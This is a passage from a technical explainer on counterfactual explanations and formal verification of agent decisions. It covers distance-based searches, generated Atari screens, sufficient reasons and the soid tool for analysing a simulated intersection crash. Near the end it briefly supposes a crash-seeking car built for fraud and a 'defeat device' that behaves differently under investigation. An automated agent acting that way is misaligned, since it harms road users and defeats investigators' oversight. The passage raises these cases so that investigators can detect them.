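- *x* is the actual input, and *x*′ is the altered input that the search adjusts.
- *f*ᵥᵥ(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered input, where the subscript stands for the model's weights *w*. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, while this search holds them fixed.
- *y*′ is the output that the questioner asks about. The squared difference measures how far the altered input misses it.
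- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the actual and the altered input.
- λ determines how much a miss counts against the distance. Maximising over λ makes any miss infinitely expensive, so the solution is the closest input that hits the target.

Wachter and colleagues solve for *x*′, then increase λ and solve again until the output is close enough to *y*′. Because this search can stop at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations. Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single closest one.

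Their suggested distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation and adds up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median distance of its recorded values from their own median. The formula divides by MADₖ, so a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute differences tends to confine the change to a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow. But the formula fails for many yes-or-no features, including the robot's assertions. If R was in the knowledge base on more than half of the recorded trips, its median absolute deviation is 0, and the formula divides by zero. Somebody has to set the weights for such features by hand, as in the table above.

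Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be exactly average. One student, whose predicted grade was slightly above average, had a grade-point average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. When distance was measured by plain squared differences, the search lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged at 38.4. After they scaled each feature by its standard deviation, the search lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grade-point average almost unchanged at 3.0. The distance measure therefore determined whether the student would conclude that grades or the exam mattered.

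The unscaled distance also produced impossible students, including one with a grade-point average of 8.4. The search gave fractional and negative values to race, which is coded as 0 or 1 in the data. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result. Every counterfactual for a Black student then changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The robot's equal-cost explanation has the same limitation, because it mentions only R although W and C also matter.

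### Agents that act on images

An agent that plays a video game from the screen takes thousands of pixel values as input. The smallest change to them that alters its decision is often one that nobody can see. Wachter and colleagues point out that computer scientists already search for such changes under the name *adversarial perturbations*. For example, the program DeepFool looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier assign it to another class.

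For a deterministic agent, such a picture still gives a true counterfactual, since the agent would have acted differently with those pixel values. This is useful to an engineer worried about fragility, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent was avoiding an enemy. Wachter and colleagues conclude that finding an input from a "possible world" is at least as important as finding a close one.

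Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained additional networks to draw a realistic altered screen. Their agents had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. Each agent's network condenses the screen into 256 numbers and converts those into a probability for each action. An agent that always takes the most probable action is deterministic, apart from ties. The method has four steps:

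1. An encoder condenses the screen into 16 numbers. A rival network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from them, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The 16 numbers therefore mostly describe parts of the scene that do not affect the choice.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to rely on the probabilities for whatever the encoder has removed.
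3. To explain a decision, the method shifts the agent's own 256-number summary towards the foil. It minimises the size of the shift plus a term that falls as the foil becomes more probable. Another network compresses the summary before the shift, which helps keep the result similar to summaries that the agent produces in play.
4. The generator draws a new screen from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

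In one pair of screens from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were removed. Other generated screens were less convincing. One from Seaquest contained two player submarines, although the player controls only one and the training data never showed two.

Olson and colleagues first tested whether the screens looked real. Thirty non-experts in machine learning rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real game screens averaged 4.97 and the counterfactual screens 4.00, a difference that was not statistically significant. Screens from a stripped-down version of the method averaged 1.93.

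Another 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see the part of the screen that contains its own ship, but both agents scored about equally well. Participants watched a video of each agent, guessed, studied 20 explanations and guessed again. Half of them saw generated screens, and the other half saw the most similar recorded screen, out of 25 million frames, in which the agent had taken a different action.

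With generated screens, the number of participants who correctly identified the flawed agent rose from 17 to 27 out of 30, and 60% also worked out what was wrong with it. With recorded screens, the number fell from 19 to 14, though not by a statistically significant amount, and 17% worked out the flaw. The recorded screens were all genuine, but many differed so much from the original that participants could not tell which difference mattered.

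The task suited the method, however. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a participant could find the flaw by noticing which object never changed. Olson and colleagues also used a different training setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its screens easier to see, which may have helped participants tell the agents apart.

Olson and colleagues' method searches over the agent's internal summary and then draws the screen. It does not guarantee that the agent will choose the foil when it receives the finished screen. Huber and colleagues tested this by giving the screens back to five agents that played Pacman or Space Invaders. The agents chose the foil in only 17% to 28% of cases.

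Their own method sorts recorded screens by the action that the agent takes in each, and trains a network to translate a screen from one group to another. Similar networks turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Training penalises the network in three cases:

- The new screen does not look like a real one.
- A classifier that imitates the agent does not assign the new screen to the foil.
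- Translating the new screen back does not restore the original.

With this method, the agents chose the foil in 46% to 70% of cases. The test may be stricter than real play, because the agents detect movement by comparing four successive frames, and Huber and colleagues supplied four copies of one frame. If an agent is deterministic, an explainer can run it once on each generated screen and discard the screens that don't make it choose the foil.

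Huber and colleagues also ran a user study with three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. One earned the most points for eating blue ghosts, one earned points only for power pills, and one earned points only for staying alive. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the answers of 81. Each participant saw five typical screens for each agent and tried to identify the object most important to that agent. The maximum score was 3.

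| Group | Participants analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Screens from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Screens from Huber and colleagues' method | 23 | 1.65 |

The third group scored significantly better than each of the others. But the groups did not differ significantly when participants chose an agent to play for them, either to earn more points or to survive longer. The explanations did not increase satisfaction either, and people who saw Olson and colleagues' screens were significantly less satisfied than people who saw no counterfactuals. Some participants complained of visual errors in the pictures.

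The exclusions make the gain in scores harder to interpret. Participants could be excluded for not looking at any of the counterfactuals, but only in the two groups that had them. Part of the gain may therefore come from comparing attentive people with a group that included some inattentive ones.

### Conditions earlier in the run

The methods for images change the agent's input at the moment of choice, but the event that made the difference may have happened earlier. Love and colleagues search for that event in robots that run on *behaviour trees*. A behaviour tree is a control program whose leaves check conditions or carry out actions. The nodes above them determine which leaves run. A sequence node runs its children from left to right as long as they succeed, and a fallback node does so as long as they fail. The robot runs through the tree repeatedly, and each pass is called a *tick*.

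The method builds a causal model automatically from the tree, with variables for whether each node ran, what it returned and which action it chose. A designer adds the variables that each leaf reads and writes, and how these depend on one another. A leaf can overwrite a variable during a tick, so the model keeps separate copies of the variable for different stages.

To answer a question, the method restores the recorded state and keeps only the variables that could have influenced the decision. It changes one variable at a time and works out the consequences. If no single change produces the foil, it tries pairs, then larger sets up to a limit, and returns every set of the smallest size that works. The distance is therefore the number of changed variables. For the delivery robot, the search would stop at R if the foil were the lift. If the foil were the corridor, no single change would work,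 and the search would go on to the pair W and C.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot chooses action *a*₂ rather than *a*₃ because a variable *X*_d is true, and *X*_d is true whenever another variable, *X*_b, is false. The search returns three explanations: *X*_d was true, *X*_b was false just before the choice, and *X*_b was already false at the start of the tick. The user can then ask why *X*_b was false at the start. That value carries over from the previous tick, so the method can repeat the search there. The delivery robot's user could similarly trace the assertion C back to the camera report that put it in the knowledge base.

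This search relies on determinism because it reruns parts of the tree, which must give the same results each time. It can also require a lot of computation. With 100 variables that could each take five other values, there are 500 single changes to try but about 20 million combinations of three changes. Love and colleagues tested the method on simulated behaviour trees, including one for the memory exercise. They report that it gave correct explanations in real time and outperformed a language-model method in both correctness and speed. The accuracy of the explanations still depends on the designer's knowledge. If the designer leaves out a link between two variables, the search may miss a cause that works through that link.

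### States the agent could never reach

Love and colleagues calculate the consequences of each change from their causal model, but they do not require the change to be plausible. Suppose the building manager never closes the ramp, so the delivery robot's knowledge base always contains R. "Without R it would have taken the lift" is still true of the program, and useful to a programmer checking the rule. However, it describes a state that never occurs, so the manager cannot use it to predict what the robot will do. Heavily penalizing changes to R makes this explanation less likely, and keeping R fixed rules it out.

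For larger agents, nobody can list the impossible states in advance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares two ways of avoiding them. Its agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system, and the agent's state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. The first way adapts Huber and colleagues' method to this kind of data, using a network that learns from recorded states and then generates the altered one. The second, RACCER, runs sequences of actions in the simulator and searches only among the states they reach. It gives priority to states that are few actions away, that the agent's own behaviour would probably lead to, and that the actions reach reliably despite random events.

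RACCER has three versions. The original uses a tree search from the current state. RACCER-Advance also searches forward from the current state, but with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best action sequences found so far. RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm but starts several steps in the past. Gajcin and colleagues ran all four methods on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot, and each found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

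| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL, adapted | About 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it satisfied three rules, one of which was that no station holds more bikes than its capacity. A state can satisfy all three and still never occur, so 82% may overstate how many of the generated states the system could reach. An explainer could filter out states that break the rules, but someone would have to write the rules first. RACCER doesn't need them, but it makes the user wait and needs a simulator that can restart from any intermediate state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this ability to their simulator. They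 did not test the explanations on people, so it is unclear whether users would find RACCER's more useful.

The versions of RACCER also answer different questions. RACCER-Advance finds a later state in which the agent would act differently, which may help someone who wants to influence the agent's next decisions. An investigator who wants to know what would have changed a past decision needs something closer to RACCER-Rewind. But RACCER-Rewind supposes that the agent took different actions earlier, and it leaves open what would have made a deterministic agent take them. (The six works that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups under "counterfactual sequence" also change actions, but in order to compare what follows from them.)

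Requiring realistic states can also hide faults. Suppose a smudge on the camera lens would make the delivery robot miss a crowd and take the corridor when the floor is dry. If the lens has always been clean, a search that accepts only states resembling past records will not find this fault. An investigator would therefore have reason to run the search both with and without the constraint after an accident.

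## Proving from the program what an agent would have done

A successful search finds one altered input on which the agent acts differently. If a search finds none, the agent might still act differently on an input that the search never tried. A claim that a car would have stopped for any pedestrian in its path therefore needs a proof, because it covers every input in a range.

The delivery robot has only eight possible knowledge bases, so running it on all eight proves what it would do in each case. With 40 assertions, there would be about a trillion. But we can tell from the rule, without running the robot, that it takes the ramp whenever its knowledge base contains W and R. Formal methods automate this reasoning by translating the program into logic and using a solver to check what follows.

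### Facts that guarantee a decision and facts that can change it

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a decision program as a function from yes-or-no facts to a yes-or-no decision. For the question of whether the robot takes the ramp, the function is

*ramp* = R ∧ (W ∨ C)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A *sufficient reason* is a set of the actual facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. It must also contain nothing superfluous, so that taking away any member breaks the guarantee. To find the robot's sufficient reasons, we hold some assertions fixed and let the others come and go:

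| Held fixed | Is the ramp guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| W and R | Yes |
| C and R | Yes |
| W and C | No: without R, the robot takes the lift |
| R only | No: without W and C, it takes the corridor |
| W only | No: without R, it takes the lift |
| C only | No: without R, it takes the lift |

The sufficient reasons are therefore {W, R} and {C, R}.

A *contrastive set* is a set of actual facts that can be changed to alter the decision while all the other facts stay the same. It too must contain no unnecessary facts. The robot's contrastive sets are {R} and {W, C}, which match the two changes found in the search for the smallest change.

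*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines both kinds of set in logic. Let τ be the set of actual facts, let *D* be the statement that the program makes its actual decision, and let ⊨ mean "guarantees".

- A set σ ⊆ τ is a sufficient reason if σ ⊨ *D* and no smaller part of σ guarantees *D*.
- A set ρ ⊆ τ is a contrastive set if the facts in τ outside ρ do not guarantee *D*, and this is not true of any smaller part of ρ.

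A fact outside the fixed set may keep its actual value or take another. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) makes explicit that if a feature has more than two possible values, a contrastive set requires only that some new value alters the decision. The set therefore identifies which features to change, but not which new values would alter the decision.

### How each family of sets determines the other

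Ignatiev and colleagues' main theorem is that a set of facts is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares at least one fact with every contrastive set and would no longer do so if any fact were removed from it. The same holds with sufficient reasons and contrastive sets swapped.

For the robot, a set that meets both {R} and {W, C} must contain R and one of the other two assertions, which gives {W, R} and {C, R}. Conversely, a set can meet both {W, R} and {C, R} by containing R or by containing both W and C.

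In general, fixed facts guarantee the decision exactly when they include at least one fact from every contrastive set. If they include nothing from some contrastive set, everything in that set is free to change, so the decision can change. Conversely, if the fixed facts do not guarantee the decision, some change to the remaining facts must alter it, so the remaining facts contain a whole contrastive set. Ignatiev and colleagues derive this theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis.

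It follows that a fact belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive set, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate result. If the robot also stored an assertion that the lights were on, which its rule ignores, that assertion would appear in no sufficient reason and no contrastive set. It also follows that a fact forms a contrastive set by itself exactly when it belongs to every sufficient reason, as R does.

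Darwiche and Hirth call such a fact *necessary*, and they show that the word can mislead, because changing several necessary facts together may leave the decision the same even though changing any one of them alone would change it. For example, suppose a lamp is lit exactly when the power is on and two switches are in the same position. If the power is on and both switches are up, all three facts are necessary, because changing any one of them turns the lamp off. But the lamp stays lit if both switches are moved down.

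The theorem applies when any other decision counts as a change, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that it does not extend to a named foil. If the foil is the corridor, the robot's only contrastive set is {W, C}, and the smallest sets that meet it are {W} and {C}. Neither guarantees the ramp, since without R the robot would take the lift. But each guarantees that the robot avoids the corridor, so we can keep the duality by treating the decision as "not the corridor" instead of "the ramp".

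### "Because" and "even if"

Darwiche and Hirth use sufficient reasons to give exact meanings to some everyday explanations. Their example is a program that admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, high grades, or work experience.

Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. Her admission has one sufficient reason, so the program admitted her *because* she passed the exam and has high grades. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. His admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that he passed the exam and had applied before, and the other is that he passed the exam and had work experience. Darwiche and Hirth allow "because" only if there is exactly one sufficient reason, so they don't use it for Greg. They describe his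 case with a *complete reason*, which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or": he passed the exam, and he had applied before or had work experience.

By this standard, the complete reason the robot took the ramp is R ∧ (W ∨ C). It is therefore wrong to say that the robot took the ramp because its knowledge base contained W and R, or because it contained C and R.

An "even if" statement describes a decision that would stand if certain facts were different, because of other actual facts. It is true if those other facts are the only sufficient reason for the decision after the change. Suppose a second program also accepts a rich hometown as one of the extra conditions, and Susan comes from one. It would have admitted her even if her grades had been low, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The first program would have rejected another applicant, Jackie, even if her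 grades had been high, because she failed the exam.

For the robot, two such statements are true. It would have taken the ramp even without W, because its knowledge base contained C and R. It would also have taken the ramp even without C, because its knowledge base contained W and R. Each statement gives the reason that remains after the change, which a bare "W made no difference" leaves out. (Whether W was nevertheless a cause of the choice depends on how one defines an actual cause.)

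Wachter and colleagues pointed out that a counterfactual may leave a person's race unchanged even though the program uses race. Sufficient reasons also help with this problem. Darwiche and Hirth describe a third program, which admits applicants with high grades if they passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has high grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The smallest change that would get her rejected is to lower her grades, which leaves her hometown unchanged. But her sufficient reasons are high grades with the exam, and high grades with the hometown, and the second shows that the program uses hometown.

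A program is biased if it treats two applicants differently when they differ only in protected features, such as hometown here. Darwiche and Hirth prove that this happens exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. This program is biased because it admits Heather but not Nancy. Both have high grades, both failed the exam, and neither is male, but Heather comes from a rich hometown. Lisa's admission was not biased, because a decision is biased only if *every* sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature, and her grades and exam were enough to admit her.

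### Finding the sets

A simple procedure finds one sufficient reason by starting with all the actual facts fixed and trying to free them one by one. Each time, a solver checks whether the decision can change while the remaining fixed facts stay the same. If it can, the procedure fixes the fact again; otherwise the fact stays free.

Suppose we try freeing W first, then C, then R. With C and R fixed, the robot takes the ramp whether or not it has W, so W stays free. If we then free C as well, the robot might take the corridor, so we fix C again. If we free R, it might take the lift, so we fix R again, which leaves {C, R}. Starting with C instead would have given {W, R}, so the order determines which reason the user gets.

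Checking every fact separately is faster, but it doesn't show that all the facts that pass can be freed together. For the robot, W and C each pass alone, but freeing both lets it take the corridor. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) warns that two features can be irrelevant individually and critical together. Its method frees features in batches only after computing a limit on their combined effect.

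Darwiche and Hirth get all the sufficient reasons at once from a circuit that tests one fact at a time. Each test has the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), where ¬ means "not", μ is what must hold if X is true, and ν is what must hold if X is false. Their method makes two changes to the circuit:

1. It adds the option μ ∧ ν to each test, since the decision does not depend on X when both conditions hold.
2. It deletes every option that requires something untrue of the actual case.

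A circuit for the robot could check R and then test W, requiring C only if W is absent. The test of W is then W ∨ (¬W ∧ C). The first step adds C as a separate option, giving W ∨ (¬W ∧ C) ∨ C. The second step deletes the option with ¬W, since the robot did have W. This leaves W ∨ C, and adding the check of R gives the complete reason, R ∧ (W ∨ C). Without the first step, the method would have left only R ∧ W and missed {C, R}. The method takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, even though the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially. Turning the program into a suitable circuit is a separate task.

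Ignatiev and colleagues tested how practical it is to list every sufficient reason and contrastive set for a decision. They trained models made of many small decision trees on six public data sets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3, and computed the full list for every case. The average time per decision ranged from 0.1 to 16.9 seconds, depending on the data set, and the slowest decision took 193 seconds. The average number of sufficient reasons per decision ranged from about 2 to about 59, so someone who receives only one may be missing most of them.

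Contrastive sets tended to be smaller, and in one experiment they exposed a flaw in a model that distinguished real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For one real image of a 6, changing a single pixel near the edge was enough to change the model's answer. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges of its fakes, and the model had learned to use them to identify fakes.

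### What the computations cost

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared how hard such questions are for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. These included decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches can merge again, and linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

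| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* facts alter the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do any *k* or fewer of the actual facts guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these facts get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

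"Polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial method for solving these problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For the coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed solution is hard. The #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete ones.

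The third row is about finding a reason with few facts, which is a stronger requirement than having no superfluous ones. In a decision diagram, the one-by-one procedure finds a reason with no superfluous facts in polynomial time, since it needs only one easy check per fact. Contrastive sets are easier to handle. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all of them for a decision tree in polynomial time. The shortest sufficient reason is then the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from each contrastive set. Finding that set is NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this method is often faster in practice than looking for the shortest reason directly.

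The last row counts cases, which gives a figure between "would" and "might". If R is certain to be in the robot's knowledge base and the other two assertions are open, the robot takes the ramp in three of the four possible cases. This is a probability of 75% only if each open assertion is as likely to be present as absent, independently of the other.

These results describe the worst cases. A particular neural network may be easier, but size remains a serious obstacle in practice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out that existing methods need a number of checks proportional to the number of inputs, and that each check is an NP-complete problem. It reduces the computation by starting from a simplified network and adding detail only as needed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that add up the outputs of small parts, each of which reads one feature.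 The number of checks grows only logarithmically for these networks, but the paper acknowledges that such checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models in general.

Boumazouza and colleagues give an idea of the sizes that are feasible. They used a laptop-class processor to explain networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs. An earlier exact method, VeriX+, gave one set of averages when it worked alone and another when their own method first removed irrelevant features:

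| Network | VeriX+ alone | With FAME first |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 seconds | 224 features, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 seconds | 114 features, 34 seconds |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 seconds | 333 features, 9 seconds |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 seconds | 322 features, 138 seconds |

Removing features first usually gave a shorter explanation, though not for the fully connected network that reads signs. The digit images have 784 pixels, so even a sufficient reason of 224 pixels covers more than a quarter of the image and would be hard to interpret.

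The guarantees also cover only small changes to the image, at most 0.05 per free pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They therefore show that faint disturbances to those pixels would not change the network's classification, but not what the network would do if something covered part of the sign. For a larger network that classifies small colour photographs, exact methods were too slow, so Boumazouza and colleagues could produce only explanations that may contain unnecessary pixels.

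### Questioning a whole program

An agent's decision usually depends on more code than a single trained model. Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid that analyses the whole decision program, including the code that prepares a model's inputs and acts on its output. An investigation has five steps:

1. The investigator chooses a critical moment from the logs. The logged facts become equations, such as "the other car's position = 1.376" and "the other car's signal = right".
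2. The investigator changes some equations. A new value specifies one counterfactual case, and a range such as "between 1.0 and 1.5" specifies a whole family.
3. soid runs the program *symbolically*, with unknowns in place of the values that may vary. At each branch, a solver checks which ways the program could go, and the run splits if it could go both ways. Every possible path ends up as a formula.
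4. The investigator describes a behaviour, such as "the car moves".
5. A solver called Z3 checks whether the agent would, or might, behave that way.

For the robot, a symbolic run with all three assertions unknown has three outcomes. The robot takes the ramp if (W ∨ C) ∧ R, the lift if (W ∨ C) ∧ ¬R, and the corridor if ¬W ∧ ¬C. These three formulas cover all eight knowledge bases.

In symbols, let φ describe the range of cases, *F* the actual case, Π the possible paths through the program, and β the behaviour. The two kinds of counterfactual then become:

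- **Would:** for all values, (φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π) → β.
- **Might:** there exist values for which φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π ∧ β.

The part ¬*F* excludes what actually happened. If a "would" claim fails, the solver returns a counterexample, and if a "might" claim succeeds, it returns a case that satisfies the claim. For example, if we ask whether the robot would take the ramp whenever its knowledge base contains R, the solver returns the knowledge base without W and C. The investigator can use such a case to choose the next question.

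Judson and colleagues impose two conditions on the cases. Under the *non-backtracking* condition, the counterfactual run must match the actual run at every moment before the critical one. At the critical moment, the investigator may set the inputs and state without explaining how they came about, which resembles Lewis's small miracle. For example, the investigator can suppose that the robot's camera shows an empty corridor at that moment, while everything the robot recorded earlier stays the same.

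The *scope* condition holds the inputs from the environment fixed after the critical moment, so soid can establish that the robot would choose the corridor but cannot calculate the 12 minutes. The investigator also sets a deadline for the decision, because a program could run forever in a case that never occurred.

### Three cars that acted alike

Judson and colleagues' main example is a crash at an intersection. A self-driving car without the right of way enters the intersection after its sensors detect another car signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight and the two collide.

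Three quite different cars could have done this. A *reasonable* car enters because the other one appears to be turning off. An *impatient* car enters regardless of the risk. A *crash-seeking* car, perhaps built for insurance fraud, looks for chances to collide and drives on when there are none. Both the reasonable and the crash-seeking car could have entered on the prediction that a crash was unlikely, so even a true statement of that prediction would not tell them apart. Two counterfactual questions do:

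| Car | Might a different turn signal have kept it still? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

The reasonable car's choice depends on the signal. The crash-seeking car would have waited in order to tempt the other car into its path.

To test this, Judson and colleagues used one driving program in C and trained three versions of its decision model by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They penalised the reasonable version heavily for crashes and also rewarded it for speed. They rewarded the impatient version only for speed, and the crash-seeking version mostly for crashes. The simulator played no part in the analysis, since soid used only the code and the logs. The table gives results for several questions, with times averaged over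 ten runs for each car:

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Time | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it enter? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 seconds | 1 |
| Might it have stayed still if the signal could vary? | Yes | No | No | 8 seconds | 3 |
| The same, with an irrelevant third car present? | Yes | No | No | 16–17 seconds | 3 |
| Might it have stayed still if the signal and the other car's position could vary? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 seconds | 19 |

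The last question is broader than the one about arriving first. It includes every case in which only the signal changes, so the reasonable car's "yes" follows from its answer to the second question. The crash-seeking car's "yes" adds information, because changing the signal alone never kept it still. The measured answers therefore distinguish the three cars, although the reasonable car's answers are yes and yes rather than yes and no.

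Letting the position vary over a range made the analysis about 20 to 30 times slower, and most of the extra time went into the symbolic run. This slowdown matters because driving programs depend heavily on continuous quantities such as position. The third car added no paths but doubled the time.

Judson and colleagues also asked each question in its "would" form, to find out whether the car would always have entered. They report that this took nearly the same time as the "might" form, which looks for one case in which the car stayed still, unlike the usual experience with program verification. The times were close when only the signal varied, but for individual cars the two forms' times differed much more when the position varied too. For the crash-seeking car, the "would" form took 166 seconds and the "might" form took 280.

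A second example shows why it can help to analyse the code around a model. A program estimates a person's health risk with a decision tree that uses body mass index. The program expects kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, so the index comes out about 700 times too low and the tree reports a low risk. An analysis of the tree alone would find nothing wrong with it. The investigator used soid to check whether any weight would have produced a high-risk result, and it found one in 4 seconds. The weight needed would be about 700 times too high, which would alert an investigator to the units.

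### What the proofs depend on

A proof about a program applies to an accident only if that program was running at the time and the logs are accurate. soid relies on both being true. Judson and colleagues mention tamper-resistant logging as a safeguard, and the danger of a "defeat device" that makes a product behave differently under investigation. Investigators also need access to the program, which a manufacturer may resist giving. soid handles only deterministic programs, and the models in its tests were much simpler than the deep neural networks in many current agents. Judson and colleagues suggest using neural-network verifiers for those networks, but the size limits described above would then apply.

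The findings also depend on which cases the investigator chooses to ask about. soid leaves that choice to an expert. It does not look for the closest case or require that a case be realistic, because Judson and colleagues doubted that anyone could define a suitable distance for large programs and complex surroundings. If the investigator had asked only about the turn signal, soid would have returned the same answers for the crash-seeking car as for the impatient one. A pattern of answers can also have an innocent explanation. A cautious car would, like the impatient one, enter whatever the other driver signalled if a fault made it register every signal as a right turn, and the investigator would need to ask further questions to find the fault.

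Because of the scope condition, soid can prove that a different turn signal would have kept the reasonable car still, but not that the cars would then have avoided a collision.

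## Omitted assertions and decisions with more than one sufficient reason

Asking what an agent would have done without a certain assertion sounds precise, but "without" can mean at least four things:

- The assertion is missing from the knowledge base.
- The knowledge base contains its negation instead.
- The knowledge base marks it as unknown.
- The assertion is false in the world as well, and the agent's sensors report this correctly.

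The difference matters because agents treat missing information differently. The delivery robot follows a *closed-world rule*, treating any statement missing from the knowledge base as false. Without W, it acts as if the floor were dry. A more cautious robot could follow a *default rule*, assuming that the floor is wet unless the knowledge base contains a statement that it is dry. Another could follow the closed-world rule but wait for a new sensor reading whenever the state of the floor is unknown.

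Suppose that one day the floor is wet, the corridor is empty and the ramp is open. The knowledge base contains W and R but not C, so all three robots take the ramp. Changing W then has these results:

| Change | Closed-world rule | Default rule | Closed-world rule that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete W | Corridor, 7 minutes | Ramp, 8 minutes | Corridor, 7 minutes |
| Replace W with "the floor is dry" | Corridor, 7 minutes | Corridor, 7 minutes | Corridor, 7 minutes |
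| Mark W as unknown | Corridor, 7 minutes | Ramp, 8 minutes | Waits for a reading |
| Suppose a dry floor, reported as dry | Corridor, 4 minutes | Corridor, 4 minutes | Corridor, 4 minutes |

If an investigator deleted W from the default-rule robot, it would take the ramp again, and the investigator might conclude that the floor report did not matter. Replacing W with "the floor is dry" would show that the report did matter. Investigators need the same care when they delete a document from a language-model agent's search results.

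The same decision can have different outcomes. For example, the original delivery's corridor trip takes 12 minutes if someone deletes W and C, but 4 minutes if the floor is dry and the corridor is empty.

Deletion may also fail to remove the assertion. If the knowledge base contains "the cleaner has just mopped" and a rule that mopped floors are wet, the robot can derive W again after the investigator deletes it. The investigator then has to delete whatever supports W too, or block the inference.

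Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, omit an event from a recorded sequence by removing it and going through the rest in order, keeping each event only if its preconditions still hold. They can also force an event to happen regardless of its preconditions. In their firing-squad example, they remove the captain's signal but force the second rifleman to shoot. The first rifleman sees no signal and does not shoot, but the prisoner still dies. For the robot, removing the camera's report of a crowd would also remove the later step in which the robot stores C.

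### Where the but-for test fails

From here on, "without" means deletion, and the robot is the original one with W, C and R in its knowledge base. Lawyers use the but-for test to determine whether the result would have occurred without X. R passes this test, but W and C each fail because there are two sufficient reasons for the ramp, and deleting either assertion leaves one of them intact. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

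If failing the test meant having no influence, neither W nor C would have influenced the robot's decision to avoid the corridor, even though nothing else kept it out.

Deleting both W and C shows their joint effect, but it does not settle whether to call W a cause, C a cause, or only the two together a cause.

### Two definitions of an actual cause

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl proposed applying the but-for test under altered circumstances. For example, W makes no difference while C is present, but it would if C were absent. They published their definition of causality in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) then restricted which circumstances one may alter.

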